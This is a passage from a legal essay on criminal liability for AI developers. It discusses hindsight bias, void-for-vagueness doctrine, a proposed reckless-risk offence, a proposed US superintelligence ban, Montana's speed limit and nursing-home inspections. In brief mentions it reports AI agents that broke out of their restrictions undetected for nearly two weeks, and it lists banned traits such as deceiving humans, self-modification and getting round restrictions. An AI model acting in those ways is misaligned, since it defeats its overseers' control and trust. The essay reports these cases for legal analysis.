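AI developers would be especially exposed to hindsight bias because careful companies write down many dangers that never materialise. Suppose Alder's staff list forty ways its model might cause deaths, and one of them happens. The prosecutor can show the jury the memo in which staff predicted the disaster, and the other thirty-nine dangers will seem irrelevant. According to the German researchers, people explaining an event concentrate on the facts that pointed towards it and largely ignore the rest.

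Courts could try to keep the outcome from whoever judges the risk. For example, an expert witness could receive only the information the developer had before the release. But hiding the outcome would be impossible after a famous disaster. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, the most effective remedy was an expert who said the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent. Given that figure, participants judged the farmer's recklessness and negligence about equally whether or not the flood came, although they still wanted to punish her more if it did. But a jury in an AI trial would probably hear two experts give very different figures.

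Jurors should not ignore the outcome completely, either. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision. Suppose one expert says that Birch's release had a 1 in 100 chance of causing mass deaths and another says 1 in a million. A juror who at first thinks the higher figure is 70 per cent likely to be right should be more than 99.99 per cent sure of it once the deaths have happened. The deaths are evidence of how dangerous the model was, but they don't show that Birch's managers knew of the danger, which the prosecution also has to prove.

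A strong enough hindsight bias could make people spend too little on precautions, although Kamin and Rachlinski expect the bias to make them spend too much. Suppose that a conviction costs a firm $100 million and that, after a disaster, juries would convict it 95 per cent of the time if it had spent $10 million on precautions, 90 per cent if it had spent $20 million and 85 per cent if it had spent $30 million. If prosecution were certain, the firm's total expected costs would be $105 million, $110 million and $115 million, so it would spend as little as possible. Its only reason to spend more would be to avoid prosecution by preventing the disaster.

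Under the listed-tests offence, the jury would decide only whether the developer had completed and filed the tests, so knowing about the deaths should matter much less. Hindsight could still affect a legislature that wrote its list of tests just after a disaster and focused on preventing a repeat.

### Proving a risk before anyone is hurt

A prosecutor could also charge Birch before its model had hurt anyone, and jurors might then make the opposite mistake of underestimating the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may do this with events that have not happened yet. Three quarters of their planning committee thought the flood too unlikely to justify hiring an operator.

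The committee had far better evidence than a jury in an AI case would have. A meteorologist told it that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years, and dock inspectors described how often boats had broken loose. A new AI model has no such history. Birch's tests could show that the model gives accurate instructions for making a virus. For many people to die, somebody would also have to want to use those instructions, get the materials, and succeed where they would have failed without the model. The experts could learn little about the first two steps from laboratory tests, so they would have to estimate how likely those steps are.

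In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told jurors about the dangers of AI, including cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. But the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments, and the judge had warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that Russell's evidence did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken any specific commitment. General evidence that AI is dangerous would be just as incomplete in a trial of Birch, because the prosecution would have to show what this model added to the danger.

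The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, though not that a disaster was likely. This standard of proof causes problems when experts disagree. The juror described earlier thinks that the 1 in 100 estimate has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the 1 in a million estimate a 30 per cent chance. Weighting the estimates by those chances gives a risk of about 1 in 140, which a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept. But if the juror has to be sure that the true figure was 1 in 100, they must acquit, because they think there is a 30 per cent chance that it was not.

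The verdict therefore depends on what "risk" means. If it means a fact about the model that experts may get wrong, the prosecution must prove which expert is right. If it means the danger on the evidence available at the time, the juror can be certain that a risk of about 1 in 140 existed, because that figure already includes the experts' disagreement. A legislature could make early prosecutions easier by writing the second definition into the statute, but a developer could then be convicted of running a risk that later research shows never existed.

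Jurors would also have to decide how large a risk is "substantial". A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people means one death on average. Jurors could disagree about whether that is substantial, because the disaster almost certainly won't happen but could kill so many people if it did. They would then have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits, which may include medical discoveries that nobody has made yet.

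The developer's own documents would make a case much easier to prove. If Birch's managers had written that the release carried a 1 in 50 chance of mass deaths, the prosecutor could use that estimate to show both the danger and their awareness of it. Without such a document, many prosecutors would probably wait until somebody had died, so an offence written to punish danger would mostly be used to punish harm. A developer that thought the chance of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 would then have little reason to fear prosecution and, like the invented firm, might spend too little on safety.

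### What can a court learn by waiting?

A court is much better at finding out what people knew and did than at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. At Birch's trial, the engineers could testify about when they discovered the problem, whom they told and how long a repair would have taken. The jury could read the managers' replies. No legislature could have had this evidence when it wrote the schedule, and a jury needs it to decide how much Birch was to blame.

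A standard also makes the developer assess the risks itself. Birch could not rely on a completed schedule and would have to consider every danger it knew about, including those that only its own engineers could have found.

But people tend to judge their own conduct generously. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) compares rules and standards using research on how people behave, including research on self-serving bias. In one set of experiments, people read the facts of a lawsuit while playing either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each side thought the same facts favoured it. An executive who wants to release a model will probably find its risks easy to justify in the same way. Standards may therefore deter dangerous conduct less than economists would predict, although they may also deter fewer safe releases. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, and Korobkin does not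 claim to know which is stronger.

Rules can change what people think is decent behaviour as well as what they fear. Korobkin imagines a law against playing music above 100 decibels at night. Many considerate people will turn their music down because they learn from the law what their neighbours expect. But some of them may also start playing it at 99 decibels, believing that anything below the limit is acceptable. A conscientious AI developer might likewise stop looking for dangers when it finished the schedule, assuming that society expected nothing more. A vague duty would give the developer less guidance, but also less reason to assume it had done enough.

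Korobkin thinks hindsight does less damage when a court compares the defendant with normal industry practice, which the jury can establish as a fact, than when it asks what was reasonable. A standard based on industry practice is also easier to follow, because companies often struggle to weigh costs and benefits accurately even with good advice. In AI, however, the few leading companies would have a reason to keep normal practice lax.

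He concludes that neither economics nor psychology supports one form in every case, and that lawmakers have to decide which drawbacks matter most each time. A court could probably apply the reckless-risk offence well in a case like Birch's, where the managers knew of a specific danger and released the model anyway, but not where honest experts disagreed about whether there was any danger.

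## How vague may a criminal offence be?

American law limits how much a criminal statute can leave people such as Birch's managers to guess. A court can strike down a statute that leaves too much to guesswork as "void for vagueness" under the constitutional guarantee of due process. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law, sets a similar limit.

One reason for the limit is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what could send them to prison. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), Oklahoma had made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than "the current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. The US Supreme Court struck the law down because workers in any area earned a range of wages and nobody could say where a locality ended.

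The other reason is to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Jacksonville, Florida, had an ordinance against "rogues and vagabonds" and people who strolled around "without any lawful purpose". Police used it to arrest two black men and two white women who were driving to a nightclub together. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Court held that the ordinance let the police arrest almost anyone they liked. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it called this reason the more important of the two. This matters for AI because a large developer can buy good advice about a vague law, but that advice is little protection against a prosecutor who has already decided to target the company.

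The US Supreme Court doesn't require criminal laws to be perfectly clear. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) concerned an Illinois ordinance against wilfully making a noise near a school that disturbed the "peace or good order" of its classes. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 demonstrators outside a high school, and a court fined him $25. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because a person standing outside a school can tell roughly how much noise would disrupt its lessons.

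### Crimes that depend on a judgement of degree

*Nash v. United States* (1913) is the main authority for open offences. Prosecutors charged officers of companies selling turpentine and rosin with conspiring to restrain trade. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had read the antitrust statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, so the officers' guilt depended on what a jury thought unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law "is full of instances" in which a person's fate depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. For example, someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was in the circumstances they knew about. The Court upheld the statute, though it reversed the convictions because of errors in the trial judge's instructions.

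A year later, in *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes found a Kentucky law too vague. It allowed sellers to combine to raise prices as long as they charged no more than the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a normal, competitive market. The sellers were not in such a market, and Holmes wrote that making them guess its prices was to "exact gifts that mankind does not possess". The antitrust offence was different, he explained, because a large body of civil decisions and familiar business practice made it fairly easy to stay on the safe side.

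AI developers do not have either of those aids yet. Courts may strike down an open-ended law even when it covers a familiar activity. In 1998, Montana's highest court struck down a speed limit that required only that drivers keep to a reasonable speed.

English law accepts an even more open test for gross negligence manslaughter, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In *R v Misra* (2004), two junior doctors appealed against their convictions for this offence. They had failed to recognise a severe infection in a patient recovering from a knee operation, and he died. They argued that the offence was circular, because jurors had to convict if they thought the negligence bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the jury decides only whether the negligence was gross, which is a question of fact, and that criminal liability follows from the answer.

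The doctors had a point, because a jury deciding whether negligence was "gross" has little to guide it except its own sense of blame. But gross negligence manslaughter also requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that the risk was one of death, and that the victim died. A developer could commit the reckless-risk offence without anyone dying, so the scope of that offence depends more on its open-ended words.

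### What helps an open offence survive?

A fault requirement does most to reduce an offence's vagueness when the defendant has to know something definite. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a federal regulation that required drivers carrying dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable, and where feasible". A lorry carrying carbon bisulphide had exploded in the Holland Tunnel, injuring about 60 people. The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead because the government would have to prove that the company knew of a safer, practicable route and used the tunnel anyway, or that it had wilfully failed to look for one. The Court also noted that the trucking industry had taken part in drafting the regulation.

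The fault requirement in the reckless-risk offence gives developers less protection, because a developer who knew the facts but misjudged the jury's values could still be convicted.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws addressed to businesses and professionals. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A record shop that also sold pipes challenged the ordinance. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that a business can read the law before it acts and may be able to ask officials what the law means. The Court also said that a fault requirement can make up for some vagueness, especially by giving people better notice that their conduct is prohibited.

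The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Cantoni v. France* (1996). French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling products that only pharmacists could sell, including vitamin C, although other French courts had disagreed about which of these products were medicines. The European Court found the law clear enough. It said that people who run a business can take legal advice and should take special care over the risks of their work. A law can be unclear in borderline cases if it is clear in the large majority of cases.

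AI developers can afford legal advice, but the first lawyer to advise on the reckless-risk offence would have no AI cases to read, whereas the supermarket manager's lawyer could have looked up earlier decisions about vitamin C. The fact that the offence applies to experts is therefore a weaker argument for it in its early years than it would be later.

It also matters whether the court judges something that really happened. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a statute that raised the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that last category, judges had to imagine an ordinary example of the earlier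 crime and decide whether it was risky enough, without looking at what the offender had done. In Samuel Johnson's case, the crime in question was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

The Supreme Court held that the added clause was void because judges could not agree on what an ordinary example was, and the four named crimes were too different to show how much risk was needed. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct", and he quoted *Nash*. His statement is the best support an American legislature has for the reckless-risk offence.

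*Johnson* also made it harder to defend a vague law by pointing to a few clear cases, because the Court said that a vague provision is not valid merely because it plainly covers some conduct. Clear cases still help the prosecution in a particular trial, since *Hoffman Estates* held that people whose own conduct is plainly forbidden cannot complain that the law is vague for others. Birch would therefore have trouble with a vagueness defence, but another developer might still persuade a court that the whole offence was void.

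### Do heavier penalties call for more precision?

*Hoffman Estates* allowed more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of misreading a civil law are less severe. The same reasoning suggests that an offence with a 20-year sentence should be clearer than one with a small fine. The Court has sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Maynard v. Cartwright* (1988), it held that the phrase "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel" was too vague to determine which murderers Oklahoma could execute. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), four justices applied the strict criminal test to a deportation law because deportation is so severe.

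Yet some of the most serious crimes are among the most vaguely defined. Holmes pointed out in *Nash* that someone who misjudged a matter of degree could be sentenced to death, and English juries still decide whether negligence was "gross" in manslaughter cases, which can end in a life sentence. People accept this partly because everyone knows it is wrong to endanger life, so a person who comes close to manslaughter has been warned, even if they could not have said where the line was.

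How precise an offence must be therefore depends on the kind of mistake a developer might make, as well as on the length of the prison sentence. A twenty-year sentence is easier to defend for a developer who knew that its model could help kill thousands of people but misjudged how a jury would see that than for one who misunderstood a technical term and had no reason to think anyone was in danger. A legislature that wants long sentences can also require a higher level of fault, for example by reserving the longest sentences for developers who knew that deaths were practically certain, but few developers would fit that description.

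### Testing the reckless-risk offence word by word

"Substantial" is the safest of the three open terms, because the Supreme Court approved almost the same words in *Johnson*. Poor evidence about a model does not by itself make a law vague. The Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecution must prove, not when that fact is hard to prove. If two experts disagree about how much Birch's model helps a terrorist, the jury has a problem of proof. Vagueness is the problem if the experts agree on the chance of a disaster but the jurors still cannot tell whether that chance was substantial.

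Juries have always been able to treat a small chance of a terrible harm as substantial. The legislature could write this into the statute by telling jurors to consider both the probability of the harm and the number of possible deaths. That would stop a defendant from arguing that any chance below 1 per cent is too small to count, though it would not give developers a numerical threshold.

The offence is also only weakly comparable to the clause in *Johnson*, though a defence lawyer might compare them because the jury has to imagine what criminals would do with the model. The jury would consider a real model, its actual safeguards and the test results that the managers read, whereas the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore the offender's actual conduct. In any trial for endangering people, including one for firing a gun into an empty house, the judge or jury has to imagine what might have followed.

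"Unjustifiable" is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. During the First World War, Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921). The Court compared it to a law against anything that a court and jury thought unjust and harmful to the public. Recklessness offences have survived with a similar word because their other elements limit its reach. The jury weighs the justification only after finding that the defendant knowingly ran a substantial risk of death.

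With ordinary dangers, jurors also broadly agree on what counts as a good reason. Most would accept that an ambulance driver may speed but a street racer may not. They have no shared view of a company that releases a risky model because it may speed up cancer research, or because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. This leaves room for arbitrary enforcement, since a prosecutor who thinks AI has few benefits will see far more unjustifiable risks than one who is enthusiastic about it. A legislature could narrow "unjustifiable" by listing reasons that do not count, such as commercial advantage or a competitor's plans. Requiring a "gross deviation" also helps by excluding the closest cases.

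"A large number" is the weakest term and the easiest to repair. It could mean 10 people, 100 or 10,000, and there are no earlier cases to consult. A developer who knowingly endangers 12 people knows that this is wrong, and endangering even one person is already a crime in many states, so the phrase mainly determines how serious the crime is. But the clause in *Johnson* also affected only the sentence, and the Court still struck it down. A judge might interpret the phrase narrowly, but would find it hard to justify choosing a number that the legislature had left out. Replacing it with "more than 50 people", the threshold for deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of catastrophic risk, would remove the problem.

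With that change, the offence would probably survive a challenge in the United States as long as it still required recklessness. Requiring only negligence would be riskier. *Misra* shows that an English court can accept a negligence standard, but an American developer could then face prison over a danger it had never noticed, when the industry has hardly any standards to judge it by.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

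In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced S. 5493, a bill that looks much simpler than the reckless-risk offence. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

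Whether "Do not build superintelligence" is a rule depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the bill's sponsors have described in several ways. On the day they announced the bill, Sanders called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill's summary instead covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The sponsors published the full text on 23 September, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

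These definitions cover different models. Suppose an AI model does 60 per cent of a long list of office tasks at least as well as a skilled professional, and does 30 per cent of them better. It is not smarter than every human. It probably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would be illegal under the summary. It would be legal under the published text, because it beats people at fewer than half the tasks.

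The text is therefore clearer than the summary, since "most" suggests more than half. But a court would still have to decide what to count. If one expert divides human thinking into 20 domains and another divides it into 20,000 tasks, the same model could exceed half on one count but not on the other. The court would also have to decide which humans to compare the model with. Many models already beat an average adult at mathematics, law and programming, but far fewer beat the best specialist in each. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index is below half, but the index covers only freelance work and counts ties as successes.

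A company's own publicity might settle the matter in some trials. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The term generally means AI that equals human reasoning. A company that had described its model this way would struggle to persuade a jury that it had no idea the summary's definition might apply.

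The second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Overthrowing a government is a fairly definite event, but "undermining" one could mean anything from sabotaging an election to writing persuasive criticism of the president. Officials could use such a vague word against a company whose chatbot annoyed them.

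### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives other examples: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

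Reason mainly objects that the ban would cover models that companies already use. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" it, with no such qualifier.

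This shows that the ban is broad, which is different from being vague. If the words plainly cover every leading model, the developers have clear notice that they are breaking the law. In Schauer's terms the ban may be over-inclusive, but due process does not generally stop a legislature from banning more than it needs to. The breadth does make arbitrary enforcement easier, because if every leading company is guilty from the day the law takes effect, prosecutors can choose which to charge.

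Some of the wording is vague as well as broad. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence, so the bill's scope depends heavily on whether the six traits are a complete list or only examples. If they are only examples, the bill resembles the statute in *Johnson*, which also named a few varied items and then added a general phrase about risk. It is also unclear how minor a deception would count, because a chatbot that bluffs at poker is deceiving a human. A court could at least test the actual model, whereas the judges in *Johnson* had no equivalent test.

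A fault requirement would give defendants some protection. Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If courts give "reckless" its usual meaning, a developer would be safe from conviction if it had no idea that its model had a forbidden trait. But companies often discover a model's new abilities only when they test the finished model. A developer that found a forbidden ability would then know that it possessed an illegal system. To avoid finding out, a developer might test less, like the executives who prefer not to commission a risk study.

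The word "possess" also weakens the argument from expertise. Courts accept vaguer laws for professionals who can take advice, but the ban would apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable model, and "fund" might reach small investors. A hobbyist cannot work out whether a model "greatly" accelerates AI research. The sponsors' comparison of the sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons does not help much, because someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is.

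The temporary pause is much more precise. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, which a developer can calculate before training starts. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A developer could then get an answer from the regulator before risking prison, which the court in *Hoffman Estates* counted in a law's favour. But the pause would begin before the department was running, so developers could not get an answer at first.

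Most of the public argument has been about whether to ban superintelligence at all. The arguments below do not address how a court would recognise a superintelligent system. Casar defended the bill by saying that it would not pause all AI, and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees support the bill. In ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an OpenAI safety researcher says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised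 the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach".

The open wording has a reasonable defence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Congress cannot describe one by its parts, and companies could design around a fixed test score. Banning the earlier signs also leaves a safety margin, which matters if a superintelligence would be impossible to control once it existed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues for acting early, citing the OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions in July, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover.

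That defence justifies a wide ban better than an uncertain one. Congress could keep the safety margin and still specify which humans a model has to beat, how to count the tasks, and whether the list of six traits is complete. It could also postpone criminal liability for a listed trait until a regulator had told the developer that its model had that trait. The bill has little chance in the current Congress, but Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that improves itself should be a priority for the next one. When asked how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to this bill. Reason notes that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

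## What happened where rules and standards were tried?

Few governments have regulated the same conduct first by a rule and then by a standard, so there are few direct comparisons of how each works in practice. According to a paper on goals-based regulation on the UK government's website, there is little research comparing that approach with detailed rules, and regulators rarely use a pure version of either. The best evidence comes from a speed limit, nursing-home inspections, a few experiments, and criminal laws on dangerous work and failing banks.

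### Montana drops its speed limit

In December 1995, after Congress repealed the national speed limit, Montana dropped its numerical daytime speed limit for cars. It returned to an older law, known as "reasonable and prudent", which required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead. Robert King and Cass Sunstein used the change as a case study of rules and standards in *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999).

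Road deaths do not settle whether the standard was dangerous. Brown reports in *The Legendary Montanabahn* that deaths mostly followed earlier trends but jumped in 1997, and that the highway patrol's data specialist could not tell whether higher speeds were the cause. Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to the standard, because other states were raising their limits at the same time and Montana's drivers would probably have gone faster under a new numerical limit too.

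Court records show more about how the standard worked. In March 1996, an officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles along a narrow rural road at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry, there was almost no traffic, and Stanko's sports car was nearly new. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there and ticketed Stanko, but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe.

Stanko appealed to the Montana Supreme Court (*State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, 1998). The judges asked the state's attorney general how fast someone could legally drive a sound car on a clear day with little traffic. He replied that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgement. He also confirmed that the roughly 190 officers on the road had no specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal. The court held, by four votes to three, that the speed provision was void for vagueness.

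The Montana Supreme Court's objection was partly about expertise. Working out a safe speed on a hilly road means calculating how far the driver can see and how quickly the car can stop. Highway engineers normally do this and put up signs, and the court thought it unfair to expect the same of ordinary motorists or police officers. That objection is weaker for AI, because developers have the technical expertise that motorists lack. But the attorney general's answer would be just as unhelpful to a developer who asked how large a risk of mass death was too large.

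Stanko also faced two charges of reckless driving, which in Montana means driving "in willful or wanton disregard" for the safety of people or property. Officers had caught him driving over the crests of hills at 117 and 121 miles per hour in August and October 1996. He told the jury that he had chosen those speeds, that his cars were in good condition and that he had once raced stock cars. The jury convicted him on both counts, and the judge sentenced him to fines and jail. The Montana Supreme Court upheld these convictions in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the day after it struck down the speed provision in a separate decision with the same name.

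Reckless driving is also an open offence, and nobody had been hurt, but the court found the offence clear enough to apply to what Stanko had done on the first of those occasions. He knew how fast he was going, and the officers had relied on the narrow road and the blind hill as well as his speed. The reckless-risk offence is closer to reckless driving than to the speed provision, because it too requires a conscious disregard of danger. The decision supports the reckless-risk offence only to a limited extent, because Stanko had argued that the reckless-driving law was vague as applied to him, not that it was vague for everyone.

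Justice Terry Trieweiler, who had written the previous day's decision, agreed that Stanko was guilty, but he and another judge warned against a suggestion that speed alone could ever prove recklessness. In his view, the state could not convict a driver for speed alone without first announcing a numerical limit. A prosecutor in an AI case would face a similar objection if the only evidence of danger was that a model was very powerful. The case against Birch would be stronger because its managers knew of a specific danger.

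A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) considered the case of a driver accused of exceeding 100 miles per hour. The state argued that anyone driving that fast should know it was illegal. The court did not decide whether the law was too vague in his case, because it had already struck the provision down for everybody. In the same way, Birch would benefit if another developer persuaded a court to strike down the whole reckless-risk offence.

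Montana restored numerical speed limits in May 1999. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1999) set a daytime limit of 75 miles per hour on rural interstates and 70 on most other roads. It also kept a duty to drive more slowly when conditions required it. Brown attributes the change less to safety than to the earlier law's vagueness and the nuisance of very fast drivers. One state senator who had opposed a numerical limit in 1997 changed his mind after two more years of sharing the road with them.

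The old standard still influences Montana's numerical speed limits, because the state bases them partly on the speeds drivers judge suitable. According to the Montana Department of Transportation's *Speed Limits*, engineers record how fast people drive in ideal conditions. They usually start from the speed that 85 per cent of drivers do not exceed, then consider the road's layout and crash history. A study takes 9 to 12 months.

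That method needs many drivers. Eighty-five per cent of five AI developers is more than four, so the least careful company would set the limit. The Montana Department of Transportation notes that simply lowering a posted limit does not change how people drive, so a precise number does not guarantee that people will obey it.

Traffic suits rules about as well as any subject does, because engineers can set a sensible speed limit for each road and any driver can read a speedometer. Montana's experience therefore shows that a standard can fail where a good rule is easy to write, but it is much weaker evidence about releases of AI models.

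### Five hundred rules or thirty-one standards

Nursing homes are closer to AI companies in that it takes expert judgement to tell whether they are safe. In 1987 Australia began inspecting them under 31 broad standards, such as respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal regulations for nursing homes by 1986. It cut them to 357 that year, but Congress then added many more. Most American inspectors also had to check state regulations, for a total of over a thousand.

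Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems in *The Politics of Legalism*. They define a standard as a goal that leaves open how to reach it, which differs slightly from a law whose content a court settles afterwards. The Australian standards fit both descriptions. The researchers expected inspectors to disagree about them and were embarrassed to describe them to American officials.

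To measure how closely independent ratings agreed, researchers placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 Australian nursing homes during the official inspection. The nurse and the official team each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", without seeing each other's ratings. On "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and this rose to 0.96 after they discussed their differences.

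American studies had found much less agreement:

| Study | Method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | A federal team visited about a month after the state team | Both teams cited only 8 per cent of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Two teams visited at the same time | Both teams cited 58 per cent of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | A second team visited after a one-day interval | The second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited |

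Timing explains part of the difference, since homes can change between visits and the best American result came from simultaneous visits like the Australian ones. But homes would normally fix problems after the first inspection, and in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more problems than the first.

The two sets of figures also measure different things. The American percentages cover only the problems that somebody cited, while the Australian ones include standards that both sides thought the home had met. If two teams check 500 regulations and each cites ten violations, with only one in common, they agree on about 5 per cent of the violations but on 96 per cent of the regulations. This doesn't explain the whole gap. On 12 of the 31 Australian standards, fewer than half the homes got a "met" rating, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes.

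Another American result suggests that the long list was part of the problem. Researchers in Wisconsin asked pairs of nursing-home professionals to rate nine homes on just 11 criteria, and their ratings had a reliability of 0.78. A later version of this measure barely correlated (0.12) with the number of violations government inspectors cited in 65 other homes. So professionals could agree on which homes were good, but the official lists of violations did not reflect that agreement.

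### How a long list creates discretion

Braithwaite, Braithwaite and their colleagues observed 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. No American inspector could remember a thousand regulations. One said that inspectors repeatedly used about 10 per cent of them and never used most of the rest. Inspectors found violations in their own field, such as nursing or pharmacy. They would notice something wrong, look for a regulation that it broke, and then tick "met" for every regulation they had not considered.

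Detailed rules gave inspectors more options, although they were meant to limit inspectors' discretion. An inspector could cite a single problem under several regulations or, if lenient, under none. An inspector who thought a home was trying hard could cite a minor regulation, while a less sympathetic one could cite a serious regulation for the same facts.

Managers also learned what inspectors would count. If an inspector measured an activities programme by attendance, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. Managers told the researchers that they liked detailed procedures because they could prepare the right paperwork, and that "paper compliance without real compliance" was possible.

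In Australia, the inspectors could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They had to list the good and bad points they found on each, explain their ratings to the home's managers and consider any objections. They also asked residents what they thought, so two inspectors who might never agree on what good food is could still agree on whether the residents liked it.

A legislature could apply some of this to the listed-tests offence. A schedule of ten tests would be easier to enforce consistently than one of 500, because a regulator could check every item at every company. With 500 items, nearly every developer would probably miss something, so a prosecutor could choose whom to charge and how serious a charge to bring. A developer could also run tests that looked good on paper without learning much about its model, as the homes did with their activities.

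The Australian results are weaker evidence for the reckless-risk offence. Broad standards only partly explain why the inspectors agreed with one another. The inspectors also visited many homes and talked through their disagreements, and 93 per cent of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on what the standards meant. A regulator that regularly visited five AI companies could reproduce these conditions much more closely than a jury could, so the study supports giving broad standards to a supervisor more than to a criminal court.

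Braithwaite and Braithwaite also stress that inspectors can agree with one another and still be wrong. American inspectors watched staff give out medicine and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors did not do this on their first visits, so they consistently missed the problem. They agreed partly because none of them looked very deeply. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a model's most dangerous abilities may come to light only through difficult technical tests. Inspectors who relied on interviews with staff and company documents might all wrongly conclude that a laboratory was safe.

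The researchers acknowledge that their main conclusion may be mistaken, because the samples were small and a system with more regulations gives two inspectors more ways to classify the same problem differently. They also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently. The study is still unusual, because the researchers knew of almost no other data on whether business inspectors of any kind reached consistent results.

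### Does wording change what people do?

Unlike inspectors' ratings, experiments can test whether people behave better under rules or under standards, because researchers can give similar people the same task and change only the instructions.

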